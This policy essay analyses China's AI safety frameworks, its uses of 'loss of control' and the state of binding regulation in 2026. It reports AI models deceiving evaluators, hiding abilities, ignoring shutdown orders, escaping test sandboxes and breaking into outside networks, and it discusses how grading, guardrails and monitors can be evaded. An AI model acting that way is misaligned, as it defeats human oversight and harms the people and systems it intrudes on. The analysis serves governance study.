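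A second text box explains how a model's reasoning can lead to real damage. People give agents access to networks and files and the ability to run programs. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all inadequate, an error in reasoning or a bypassed safeguard results in a real operation. The box adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, escaped the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. The simulations probably include those run by the UK AI Security Institute, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network. The escapes again appear to be those of OpenAI's agents in July.

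The July incident therefore fits two classes, as a defect of the model and as a risk of its use. This overlap could lead both the developer and the company running the agent to take precautions, or it could let each assume that the other is responsible. TC260's third principle calls for clear duties for developers, service providers and users, but when a break-in happens during a developer's own testing, there is no separate provider or user to share them.

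Thorbecke reports that the American firm Frontier Security said Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in an isolated test environment during cybersecurity testing.

### What moved and what stayed

The table follows the main behaviours from the first Framework to the third.

| Behaviour | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking outside resources without permission | Future possibility, under ethics | Defect of models |
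| Deceiving evaluators or hiding abilities | Not listed | Defect of models, with reported cases |
| Refusing to shut down | Not listed | Defect of models, with reported cases |
| Starting a cyberattack unprompted | Not listed | Application risk, with reported cases |
| Escaping human control altogether | Future possibility, under ethics | Secondary risk, still a future possibility |

The 2026 Framework describes part of the 2024 scenario as already happening and adds behaviours that the scenario lacked. Most of the evidence appeared between 2024 and 2026, so TC260 could simply have been responding to it. Still, TC260 called the incidents a weakness of the technology, when it could have described them as misuse or as the failings of American companies.

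The classes overlap, because a model that disables its shutdown script has escaped the person trying to stop it for as long as it keeps running. TC260 uses the word *shikong* in its fifth principle, which now names "loss of control of agents' behaviour" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk, but not in the entry on disobedient models or its box. It still lists the escape of AI as a whole among the effects on society, ecology, culture and ethics. The entry on disobedient models doesn't explain how small failures might add up to that larger escape. A developer might fix each incident separately and never ask whether a more capable model would make the fixes useless.

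The technical countermeasures for secondary risks are also the shortest of the three sets, at about one page of the Chinese text, compared with about two for inherent risks and three for application risks. This suggests that the drafters had more to offer engineers on problems they could already observe, though length is a crude measure, and countermeasures against disobedient models would also help to prevent a wider escape.

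### Norms for catastrophe

In the opening paragraph of its principles, TC260 calls for China to "actively study consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks" (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). Studying norms is a smaller commitment than setting them, and TC260 gives no deadline and names no body to do the work. It doesn't define a catastrophe there either. Loss of control and biological weapons would be obvious candidates. Four days before the release, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both.

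The paragraph also doesn't specify whose consensus is needed. It calls for domestic and international efforts to support each other, and the fourth principle expresses hope for a broadly agreed global governance framework, which could be built partly through the new World AI Cooperation Organization. It is therefore natural to read the clause as meaning international consensus. That reading would make the clause useful in diplomacy, and it could also give China a reason to wait for other countries before binding its own companies.

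The first principle is firmer. It requires timely measures against risks that endanger the public's rights, the public interest, national security, or "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The equivalent sentence in 2024 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights. After version 2.0 came out, commentators such as Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun spoke of human survival. TC260 has now put the phrase in the text itself, in the sentence that limits its tolerance for new technology.

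### Three appendices

TC260 gives agents an appendix of their own, a framework for managing their risks, four months after China issued guidelines on agents. At nine pages, it is longer than the appendices on grading and on trustworthy AI put together. The main text sorts the risks it deals with into four groups, which the electricity company's agent can illustrate:

- **Identity and permissions:** a thief steals the agent's login, or a manager gives it access to systems it doesn't need.
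- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions and switches off alarms to reduce the number of reported faults.
- **Tools:** a criminal corrupts the weather service that the agent consults.
- **Memory:** the agent keeps acting on an old order, or on a false one that an intruder planted.

In most of these cases, outsiders or careless managers cause the problem. Only the group on reasoning and planning clearly covers failures caused by the agent's own limitations. A company that prepared mainly for the other groups would secure its agent against intruders but would not protect people from harm caused by those limitations.

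For that second kind of protection, Hu's essay in Xinhua recommends controls that work independently of the model, including separate networks, the fewest possible permissions, detection of unusual behaviour and independent audits. Hu argues that instructing an agent not to use the internet or exceed its authority can't replace cutting it off from the network and limiting its permissions. Hu also recommends that a person confirm any operation that involves money, important data or production equipment. These controls matter most for a model that may be deceptive, because they don't depend on its cooperation.

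The revised grading scheme has to cover the behaviour described in the first box. TC260's second principle keeps the three factors of version 2.0 (use, intelligence and scale) and matches the measures to the grade. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar whom state television interviewed about version 3.0, supported a similar approach in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen argued that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, so protection should be proportionate to the risk developers discover as they innovate.

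This works only if they discover the risk. A model that hides its abilities would look less intelligent than it is, receive a lower grade and get lighter safeguards, so the most deceptive systems could end up with the least supervision. The July incident also illustrates the difficulty of grading unreleased systems, because OpenAI's agents were being evaluated and had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face.

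The last appendix, two pages long, covers trustworthy AI and supports the principle on "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". It has the same title as in 2025, when its first item reserved final decisions for humans. The principle calls for a system of laws and regulations, technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Most of this wording is the leadership's formula. TC260 can't make laws, so the principle depends on other bodies acting.

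### Innovation as the first task

These additions did not displace development as a priority. In one sentence of the same opening paragraph, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of governance. Chinese officials could cite that sentence in support of either priority, but it ranks only innovation first, even though the document is about safety.

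Under the first principle, regulators should leave room for trial and error with new technology, partly through "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can test products under controlled conditions. In the box on cyberattacks, "sandbox" means the isolated computer environment that an agent may escape, and such an escape would make a supervised trial unsafe too.

Tolerating mistakes is sensible for most AI products because developers can correct them afterwards, as when a shopping assistant recommends the wrong shoes. This approach fails for the worst cases of loss of control, since a model that copies itself to a stranger's server may be beyond correction. TC260 allows for this by limiting sandboxes to mechanisms that keep risk controllable and by insisting on a safety "bottom line", but someone still has to decide before a trial begins whether a new model's mistakes will be reversible.

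Officials and experts who explained the Framework to the public said little about the disobedient models. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped draft it, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The same report discussed personal information and cooperation between industries, but not models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown. In the interview reproduced by 陈, Wen did call the separate treatment of agents and robots a "structural" change in governance, saying that what agents do online now affects the physical world.

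These explanations are more cautious than the 2025 commentaries, even though the text they explain is more alarming. The broadcasts were for a general audience and may have left out the hardest material for that reason. They may also show which parts of the Framework its drafters expect companies to work on first.

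## What is to be controlled, and by whom

Chinese officials and their advisers use *shikong* for at least four different problems, only one of which closely matches what alignment researchers mean by loss of control. "Human control" is just as vague, because official texts seldom specify which humans should have control. Some critics conclude that it means control by the party.

### Four senses of *shikong*

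*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a risk policy on the website of the evaluator METR, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition typical of safety researchers. Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

Some official uses of *shikong* concern a malfunction that nobody can stop. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns of a single machine going out of control (单体失控) in an automated warehouse, a drone swarm or a production line, and of the failure spreading until the whole system stops working. Most alignment researchers would call this an accident, because a broken sensor could cause it without the machine pursuing any goal.

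TC260 also applies the term to agents that may exceed their permissions. When the cause is a stolen login or overly broad access, this is an ordinary computer security problem, because the agent has not disobeyed anyone. A 2025 Chinese white paper on agents is closer to the researchers' meaning. It defines "behavioral loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset path, for reasons that include a mismatch in its objective, with unpredictable physical consequences. Read strictly, this would exclude an agent that only steals files, because the consequences must be physical.

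The closest match is the scenario in Framework 2.0 in which an AI copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. Like the policy on METR's website, the scenario includes self-replication and power-seeking, but it doesn't mention deception or resistance to changes in the model's goals.

In the same document, TC260 also uses *shikong* for the spread of weapons knowledge, which it warns could make "existing control systems" (现有管控体系) ineffective. In this usage, governments lose control of information. The policy on METR's website puts this danger in a separate category from loss of control.

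Chinese specialists can draw these distinctions. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, notes that Concordia AI's framework for frontier risks separates misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risk. The mixing in official texts is therefore a drafting choice or a habit, not a limit of the language. It lets an agency that has fixed warehouse robots claim progress on "preventing loss of control". It also fits the managed-risk reading, which predicted little effort to separate the two kinds of control.

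### Tsinghua's definition

The most careful Chinese attempt to define loss of control is CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Writers usually define control and treat anything short of it as loss of control.

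Li describes two dimensions of loss of control. In one, a system can't operate according to set rules or human intentions, and in the other, humans lose the ability to manage it. Under the proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if either it fails to pursue the objectives humans intended or humans can't effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The table shows what this definition covers.

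| | People can intervene | People can't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **System does what people intended** | Under control | Out of control, such as a trading program too fast for anyone to stop |
| **System does something else** | Out of control for Li; an error or misalignment for most safety researchers | Out of control on either definition |

The lower left cell matters most. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed to do what people intended, so it is out of control under Li's definition, even though the user can close the window. One advantage of this breadth is that it covers a model that misbehaves while its operators can still stop it. A regulator who waits until people can no longer intervene has probably waited too long. But the definition also covers almost every faulty product, so a regulator would need another test to decide which failures deserve urgent attention.

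Li then lists the weapons-knowledge case under the same definition, but it fits awkwardly. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what a human intends, and its developer can still switch it off. The case meets the definition only if "human-intended" means intended by the developer or the state.

To clarify who is in control, CISS borrows two tests from international law on a state's responsibility for armed groups. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips a group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The two tests lead to different conclusions about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI built and ran the agents, which looks like overall control, but there is no sign that anyone ordered the attack, as effective control would require. However, the tests are designed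 to assign responsibility, and a company could be responsible for an agent it cannot stop.

### Alignment with rules, alignment with values

Framework 3.0 similarly uses "alignment" (对齐) in two senses. In one entry, TC260 wants safety alignment to make a model "internalise safety rules" (内化安全准则). In another, it warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" (价值观对齐) and lead it to "output illegal information" (输出违法信息). Internalised rules should guide a model's actions even when nobody is checking, whereas a reader can judge from an answer itself whether it contains illegal information.

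Official texts also differ on whose values AI should follow. *新一代人工智能治理原则*, a set of principles issued by a national expert committee in 2019, states that AI should conform to "human values and ethics" (人类的价值观和伦理道德). China's binding content rules refer instead to "core socialist values".

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) mixes the two uses. It calls for developers to teach a model the real difference between safety and risk, "not only surface rules" (而非仅学习表面规则). It then recommends training on pairs of safety questions and answers, comparing safe replies with unsafe ones, and scoring several replies to choose the best. These methods are also standard outside China, but they all reward what a model writes, so a model could learn to give the preferred answer without understanding the difference between safety and risk.

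CAICT recognises this problem later in the report, where it warns of models whose behaviour is "compliant on the surface, in violation in substance" (表面合规、实质违规). It also mentions "failure of value alignment and even technology getting out of control" (价值对齐失效甚至是技术失控), as though the first were a milder form of the second. That is true if the model has failed to adopt its developer's goals, but not if it has merely given a politically unacceptable answer.

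An example shows how widely a model's results on content and shutdown tests can differ. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services. Under this standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled output should be free of 31 listed content risks. Suppose an evaluator gives two models this test and also orders each one 100 times to shut down mid-task. The scores are invented, except for seven refusals in 100, which CAICT cites for OpenAI's o3 in one experiment.

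| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000 | 960 | 850 |
| Result on the 90% test | Pass | Fail |
| Shutdown orders ignored out of 100 | 7 | 0 |

Model A's output reflects the approved values, but the model hasn't internalised a basic safety rule. Model B stops whenever it is ordered to but talks too freely about politics. Model B's developer could probably bring it above 90% with a few weeks of training on approved answers. The same training would do little for Model A, because its problem doesn't appear in its answers. The two kinds of alignment overlap in some cases, such as refusing to help a terrorist, so content training has some relevance to safety, but it can't replace a test of whether people can stop the model.

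### The argument that human control means party control

Alex Colville treats the overlap as a warning in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Replying to Western researchers who saw Chinese and international views converging, Colville argues that China's "first priority is control for political ends". Colville cites the same national standard, which puts violations of core socialist values at the top of its 31 risks. Sample test questions, partly created by a key body involved in drafting the standard, treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both praised government policy and named no programmes.

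Colville also points out that ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to this standard, and infers that they probably understood "safety" in the pledge in the same sense as in the standard. This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a company can both help write content rules and promise to test for dangerous abilities, and its staff may see these as separate jobs. Colville doesn't dismiss catastrophic risks and thinks scientists in both countries are right to discuss them.

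Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* extends the argument to the leadership's slogan, reading "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a demand for political loyalty. It cites the deepfake rules, which require providers to keep to "the correct political direction". This reading explains the content rules well, but not why TC260 would list a model that disables its own shutdown script, since that act has no political content.

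Texts that name the controller more precisely give the critics some support. A TC260 document on ethics includes the principle "Control Remains with Humans", as translated in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), but does not specify which humans. A law scholar at Tongji University is more explicit in *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), an article on Xi's Shanghai speech. It bases Chinese policy on human primacy over AI, then explains that governance in China means cooperation among many parties "led by the government" (政府主导). Yang and colleagues do ask who controls data, computing power and models, but when they warn of a new "Leviathan", an all-powerful ruler, they mean superintelligence controlled by multinational technology companies.

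### The reply

Sheehan and Singer write of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". As that "therefore" implies, the main reply to Colville is that the party can control AI only through the people who run it. Party leaders instruct regulators, who instruct companies, whose engineers run the models. If the engineers can't stop a model, nobody above them can stop it by giving an order. Even a party that cared only about its own power would need working shutdown controls, people who can overrule an agent, and records of what the agent has done.

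The party can control what a model says only if people can control the model at all, but a model can be under human control without being under the party's. For example, a company in Brazil could run a Chinese open model on its own servers and keep it fully under control while letting it criticise the party freely. The criticism would trouble a censor, but the company's control over the model would reassure a safety engineer.

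The reply is also stronger for some measures than for others. Cutting the power to a server works the same way whatever the motive. How well people are protected by a rule that humans make the final decision depends on the person deciding. Monitoring depends on what the monitors look for. Software that scans a chatbot's answers for banned topics won't detect an agent copying its own files, though a full log of the agent's actions could reveal both. Xi's call for "technology monitoring" therefore doesn't show, by itself, which kind of control he has in mind.

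### An AI "Chernobyl" at the Central Party School

Scholars inside the party's institutions have written for Chinese readers about AI escaping human control. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) proposed safeguards against an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng Chunlu was then a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. A major state-funded project on national security law supported the work.

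Weng's literature review mixes the senses of *shikong*. Under the heading "technology out of control" (技术失控), it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI that improves itself faster than humans can control, Dario Amodei and colleagues on a cleaning robot with a badly specified goal, and a Chinese legal scholar on the danger that foreign chatbots will spread hostile ideology and infringe China's digital sovereignty.

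The proposals, however, deal mostly with machines that people can't stop. Weng wants planners to treat the worst case as certain, whereas the earlier think-tank report gave loss of control a lower priority because it seemed unlikely. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that doesn't depend on their software. Monitors would examine a system's underlying reasoning as well as its output. Developers would be liable for life for extreme accidents, and a system that escaped control would destroy itself (失控即自毁). If one country detected an extreme risk, it could force a freeze on the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide.

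Some of this is impractical. Weng would class any model that writes code by itself as high-risk and audit it monthly, but by late 2026 that category would include every leading model. Weng also says an AI must have an ethics module it can't bypass, but nobody knows how to build one. The paper ends by suggesting that some people in vital jobs live entirely apart from AI, like the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's science fiction, so that AI can't learn how they think.

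Weng's paper shows only that a researcher at the party's main school could treat runaway AI as a domestic security problem without addressing a foreign audience. It is a student's work, not party policy, and officials ignore many of the bold proposals that Chinese academics publish. Weng also warns that a system for controlling a risk will have merely "declaratory" (宣示性) significance if those who create the risk face only light liability. Sceptics make a similar complaint about the Frameworks.

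Other scholars close to the party depart further from the official line. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang, one of whom is affiliated with a university party committee's student affairs department, fear a "reverse" alignment in which AI reshapes human values. This would happen first through deception, then as people cede sovereignty to AI, and finally through a kind of colonisation. They propose a balance between humans and AI as two "subjects", which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI always under human control.

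### When the two kinds of control diverge

Suppose a city's police use an AI agent to find people who may be planning a protest. The agent is allowed to search street camera footage and travel records. Without anyone's authorisation, it also breaks into a hospital's patient files, and its list of suspects improves. An engineer at the company that built the agent notices the intrusion and wants to shut it down. The police chief orders the engineer to leave it running for four more days, until a sensitive anniversary has passed.

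A safety researcher would side with the engineer because the agent has learned that breaking its limits produces better results, and it may break others or start hiding what it does. The police chief sees an agent doing its job. The chief's order also satisfies the rule that humans make the final decision, which doesn't specify whose decision prevails when two people disagree. TC260's first principle, which calls for timely measures against threats to the public's rights, would support the engineer, but an engineer is unlikely to win that argument with the police.

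The example is consistent with the reply to Colville, since the party as a whole has good reason to fear an agent that breaks into hospitals and might break into police systems next. But it shows that the shared interest may not extend to the official who gives the order. And the people under surveillance would have a complaint even if the agent had stayed within its permissions. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out such abuse by governments.

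The two kinds of control could diverge again after the agent is switched off. Other users of the same model would need to know about the intrusion, and Weng's worldwide freeze would work only if the country where the intrusion happened reported it. But officials would have reasons to say nothing, such as protecting the city's reputation or the secrecy of the police operation. Weng uses Chernobyl as an example of modern technology turning against its makers but doesn't discuss the secrecy around it. The Soviet government announced the 1986 accident two days after the explosion, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

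## Whether the language has become binding

No Chinese law or regulation in force in early December 2026 expressly requires an AI developer to assess or prevent loss of control. Officials have used the term in guidance and in plans for future standards. The duties they can enforce mainly concern banned content, labels on AI-generated material and the protection of children.

### Standards on the drawing board

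TC260's draft AI Safety Standards System of January 2025 was the first attempt to turn the Framework into detailed requirements. AI Safety in China describes it as an overview of 24 existing and future standards, with new ones planned on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and agents. One proposed standard, the "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control. Guardrails are programs that check what a model is about to write or do and block it if it breaks a rule.

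The guide was only a title in a draft plan, which was not binding, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether anyone was writing it. Guardrails appeared again in April 2026 as one of TC260's six drafting priorities for the year, which it published two weeks after announcing its AI Safety Working Group. According to AI Safety in China, the other five were risk grades for AI applications, the maturity of companies' security, humanlike chat services, agents, and data protection. Loss of control was not a separate priority. A guardrails standard could cover it, but the drafters could also limit the standard to filters for banned words.

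The working group has members who could write the broader version. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. Researchers at Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory have built AgentDoG, a guardrail that flags an agent's unsafe actions and diagnoses what went wrong, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia has also joined the group, so its reporting on this work is well informed but not disinterested.

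TC260 called for drafters of the risk-grading standard in September 2025, and more than six months later it still listed the subject among those to be drafted. Even a finished standard would need another rule to attach duties to each grade.

TC260 has produced more on agents. Its 90-page report maps 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the report deals with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to others. Concordia AI sees some concern about loss of human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene, but expects a general security framework to come first. On 1 July 2026, TC260 also released a practice guideline for people and organisations that install and run agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American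 technology trade group, describes the guideline as intended to help them assess, operate and retire agents securely under existing laws. The guideline is advice for users and adds no requirements for developers to meet before release.

The industry ministry, MIIT, has its own AI standards committee, which published a draft plan in March 2025. The plan included work on interpretability, risk classification and agent safety, and allowed two to three years for it. That deadline has not passed, so the lack of results so far is only weak evidence of neglect.

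### Labels and banned content

The labelling standards, which Sheehan and Singer list among the first results of TC260's plan, are an example of a finished requirement. A mandatory national standard that took effect in September 2025, a year after the first Framework, specifies how companies must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

Labels were easier to regulate than loss of control, because an inspector can see whether a label is there. Ease of inspection doesn't explain China's content rules as well. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise society must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, and is adequately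 transparent and reliable to pass. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the Measures, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses.

The national standard for generative AI services uses a list of 31 risks and a 90% pass mark to measure whether answers uphold core socialist values, even though that is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues take the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators would be willing to set similar ones for dangerous abilities. A test of whether a model stops on command would be no vaguer, since a tester would only need to count how often it refuses. A model that recognised the test might behave better than usual, but the same is true of a test for banned content.

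The content standard is formally voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to follow it because it sets out how to meet the Measures' requirements before release. The CAC could take the same approach to loss of control by adding a shutdown test to the security assessment. A company's lawyers might object that Article 17 applies because a service can influence public opinion, which has little to do with whether an agent obeys a shutdown command. That objection has some force, but most leading Chinese chatbots already go through the assessment, so adding the test would not require a new agency or licence.

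### An article for the state and a plan for officials

On 28 October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which has the highest legal rank of the instruments discussed here. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

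This article requires action only from the state. The legislature placed it in the chapter on "support and promotion", set no deadline and attached no penalty. AI Safety in China calls it mainly a policy signal and finds that it creates no new obligations for developers and mentions no specific AI risks, not even the use of AI for cyberattacks.

Article 20 may matter more as a legal basis for later rules, because the CAC needs higher legal authority before it can add to companies' obligations. Before the amendment, a CAC official who wanted every frontier developer to test for dangerous behaviour would have had to stretch articles written for websites and networks. The same official could now cite a law that requires the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. A court or the legislature might find that sentence too general to support such a heavy obligation, but Chinese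 departments have issued rules on weaker legal grounds.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 binds officials in a similar way. It lists AI security among the hazards that require what Zhang and colleagues translate as "mass monitoring and prevention". In Chinese disaster policy, this usually means that local residents watch a slope or a river and report signs of danger. The approach suits AI badly because residents can't see what a model is doing in a company's data centre. Useful monitoring would have to start with the developer, but the plan's list includes no instructions for developers.

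Zhang and colleagues infer from the list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That inference is reasonable, but the list doesn't show that they are considering loss of control in particular. TC260's emergency guideline of September 2025 better indicates what officials expect a serious AI incident to involve. According to AI Safety in China, the guideline's example of an incident at the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

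The emergency system could still impose stronger duties later. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to write frontier safety policies for the first two phases. In such a policy, a company commits to testing for named abilities and taking set precautions if a model reaches a threshold. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026 as part of a package of changes to 15 laws, but it does not describe the changes.

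### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Outside the Frameworks, the most specific government text on loss of control is about agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, jointly issued Implementation Opinions on how to regulate agents and spread their use. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official listed "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) among the risks that made the document necessary, along with privacy leaks and agents exceeding their authority.

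"Opinions" of this kind guide the bureaucracy and don't bind companies the way departmental rules do. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions" that prepare a policy framework.

The Reuters report in The Straits Times goes further and says the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside a translation, is weaker. The relevant sentence is about developing security tools to improve those abilities (提升……发现、干预、阻断、恢复能力), and it has no grammatical subject, so the one to act could be a ministry, a university or a company. It also comes in a passage about improving the tools for building agents, well before the part on safety.

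That later part has ten items. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes the following on human control:

- **Decisions.** Users keep the final say over what an agent does by itself, and someone must define which decisions only a user can make, which need the user's permission, and which an agent can make alone.
- **Behaviour.** Developers of technology should build in rules and guardrails to prevent "major risks" from an agent's improper conduct.
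- **Security.** Research should protect agents from data poisoning, tampering and "loss of operational control", and lead to methods for testing them.

The item on decisions specifies who should be in control, which most official texts do not. But in the earlier example of the police agent that broke into a hospital, the police are the user, so the guidelines would favour the chief over the engineer who wanted to stop the agent.

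None of the ten items sets a date or a fine. The closest thing to a penalty is a voluntary credit-rating scheme, in which industry bodies could lawfully discipline companies for abusing the technology or hiding defects. The CAC's official did cite a dated target, but it was the State Council's goal of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

One item in the guidelines could lead to binding duties. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies assess themselves. The regulators must act under existing laws and standards, so the guidelines direct how they use powers they already have. The three agencies also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.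 A hospital agent might therefore have to pass a safety test within a few years. The electricity company's agent from the earlier sections would probably count as sensitive too, though energy is not among the sectors listed for mandatory standards.

This approach depends on where people use an agent, so it has the same gap as the Framework's grading scheme. A developer testing a far more capable agent in its own laboratory falls under no sector and therefore has no sector regulator.

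Geopolitechs explains why the drafters may have been comfortable with that. Many Chinese experts think the American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off. The argument works for an agent that stays within its permissions, but OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs when they broke into Hugging Face two months after the guidelines came out.

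### The AI law that officials keep promising

A general AI law could close these gaps, and officials have promised one with growing urgency. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee committed itself only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. It made the same promise a year later, as Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, reported. Ministries have gone further:

- In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up the research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
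- In May the State Council put faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, as summarised in MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
- At the end of July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, spoke of speeding up the "legislative process" itself, in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.
- In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.
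- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, also of the NDRC, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法).

Sun's statement drew the most attention abroad, but it promised only research, whereas Jiang had promised legislation at home a few weeks before. Sun was therefore probably not trying to impress foreigners with China's plans. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no national AI law.

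China might pass an AI law that imposes no duties related to loss of control. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, described it in May as legislation for AI's "healthy development" and listed it under support for scientific innovation, according to Global Times. Jiang said that people must direct AI's development, but the risks he mentioned were to the economy and jobs. Wang came closest to addressing loss of control by promising safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, which would presumably include training.

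Some influential Chinese commentators oppose a general AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions for one were "not ripe" and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The legislature has meanwhile addressed AI piecemeal. In August it reviewed a draft of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

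The legislature can work quickly once it has a bill. At the same session, on 6 November, lawmakers passed the law against cross-border corruption, 73 days after its first reading on 25 August. The Third Plenum decision had ordered that law by name, but for AI it had called only for a supervision system. Also on 6 November, lawmakers ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China approved an international AI body before it had a general AI law at home. Sceptics can fairly point to that, although ratifying an agreement doesn't require ministries to settle who will regulate whom.

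### What the scholars would require

Legal scholars have been more willing than officials to write loss of control into a statute. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published several versions of a model AI law. In the spring of 2026 it outlined changes for a fourth version, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess their systems and take technical measures against catastrophes. AI Safety in China reports that the group mentions crises that begin with a technical loss of control or a chain of failures, and that it would extend the duties to AI agents. Of the Chinese drafts described here, this one comes closest to imposing the duty that existing law lacks.

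Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published their own draft in 2024, now also call for rules on loss of control and for holding someone accountable for extreme risks. A third group, at Nanjing University, released a much shorter "basic law" in April 2026. Its high-risk class includes systems that make decisions automatically or spread across borders in ways that could cause systemic harm. This is broad enough to cover both an agent that copied itself abroad and a popular video app. The Nanjing scholars deliberately left the details to later regulations, so their version would not yet specify what a developer must test.

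The scholars' influence is uncertain. According to AI Safety in China, the scholars' attention to extreme risks makes it more likely that any national law would cover those risks. Their work also helps answer the argument that the state must wait for better tests before legislating, because a duty to monitor and assess doesn't depend on a perfect test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require similar policies. Even without a reliable test for loss of control, a regulator could punish a company that had no plan or didn't follow its plan. So although the immaturity of the science explains why China has no pass mark for loss of control, it doesn't explain why developers have no duty to plan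 for it.

### Ten months for AI companions

TC260's Framework 2.0 classifies both AI escaping human control and users' emotional dependence on chatbots as secondary risks. Its guidance on both is voluntary, but the state then treated the two risks very differently.

The CAC published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, three months after the Framework came out. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. This meant that a binding rule addressed TC260's warning about emotional dependence within ten months of the Framework's release. Nearly 15 months after the release, no binding rule addressed the Framework's warning about loss of control, although TC260 had first published that warning in 2024.

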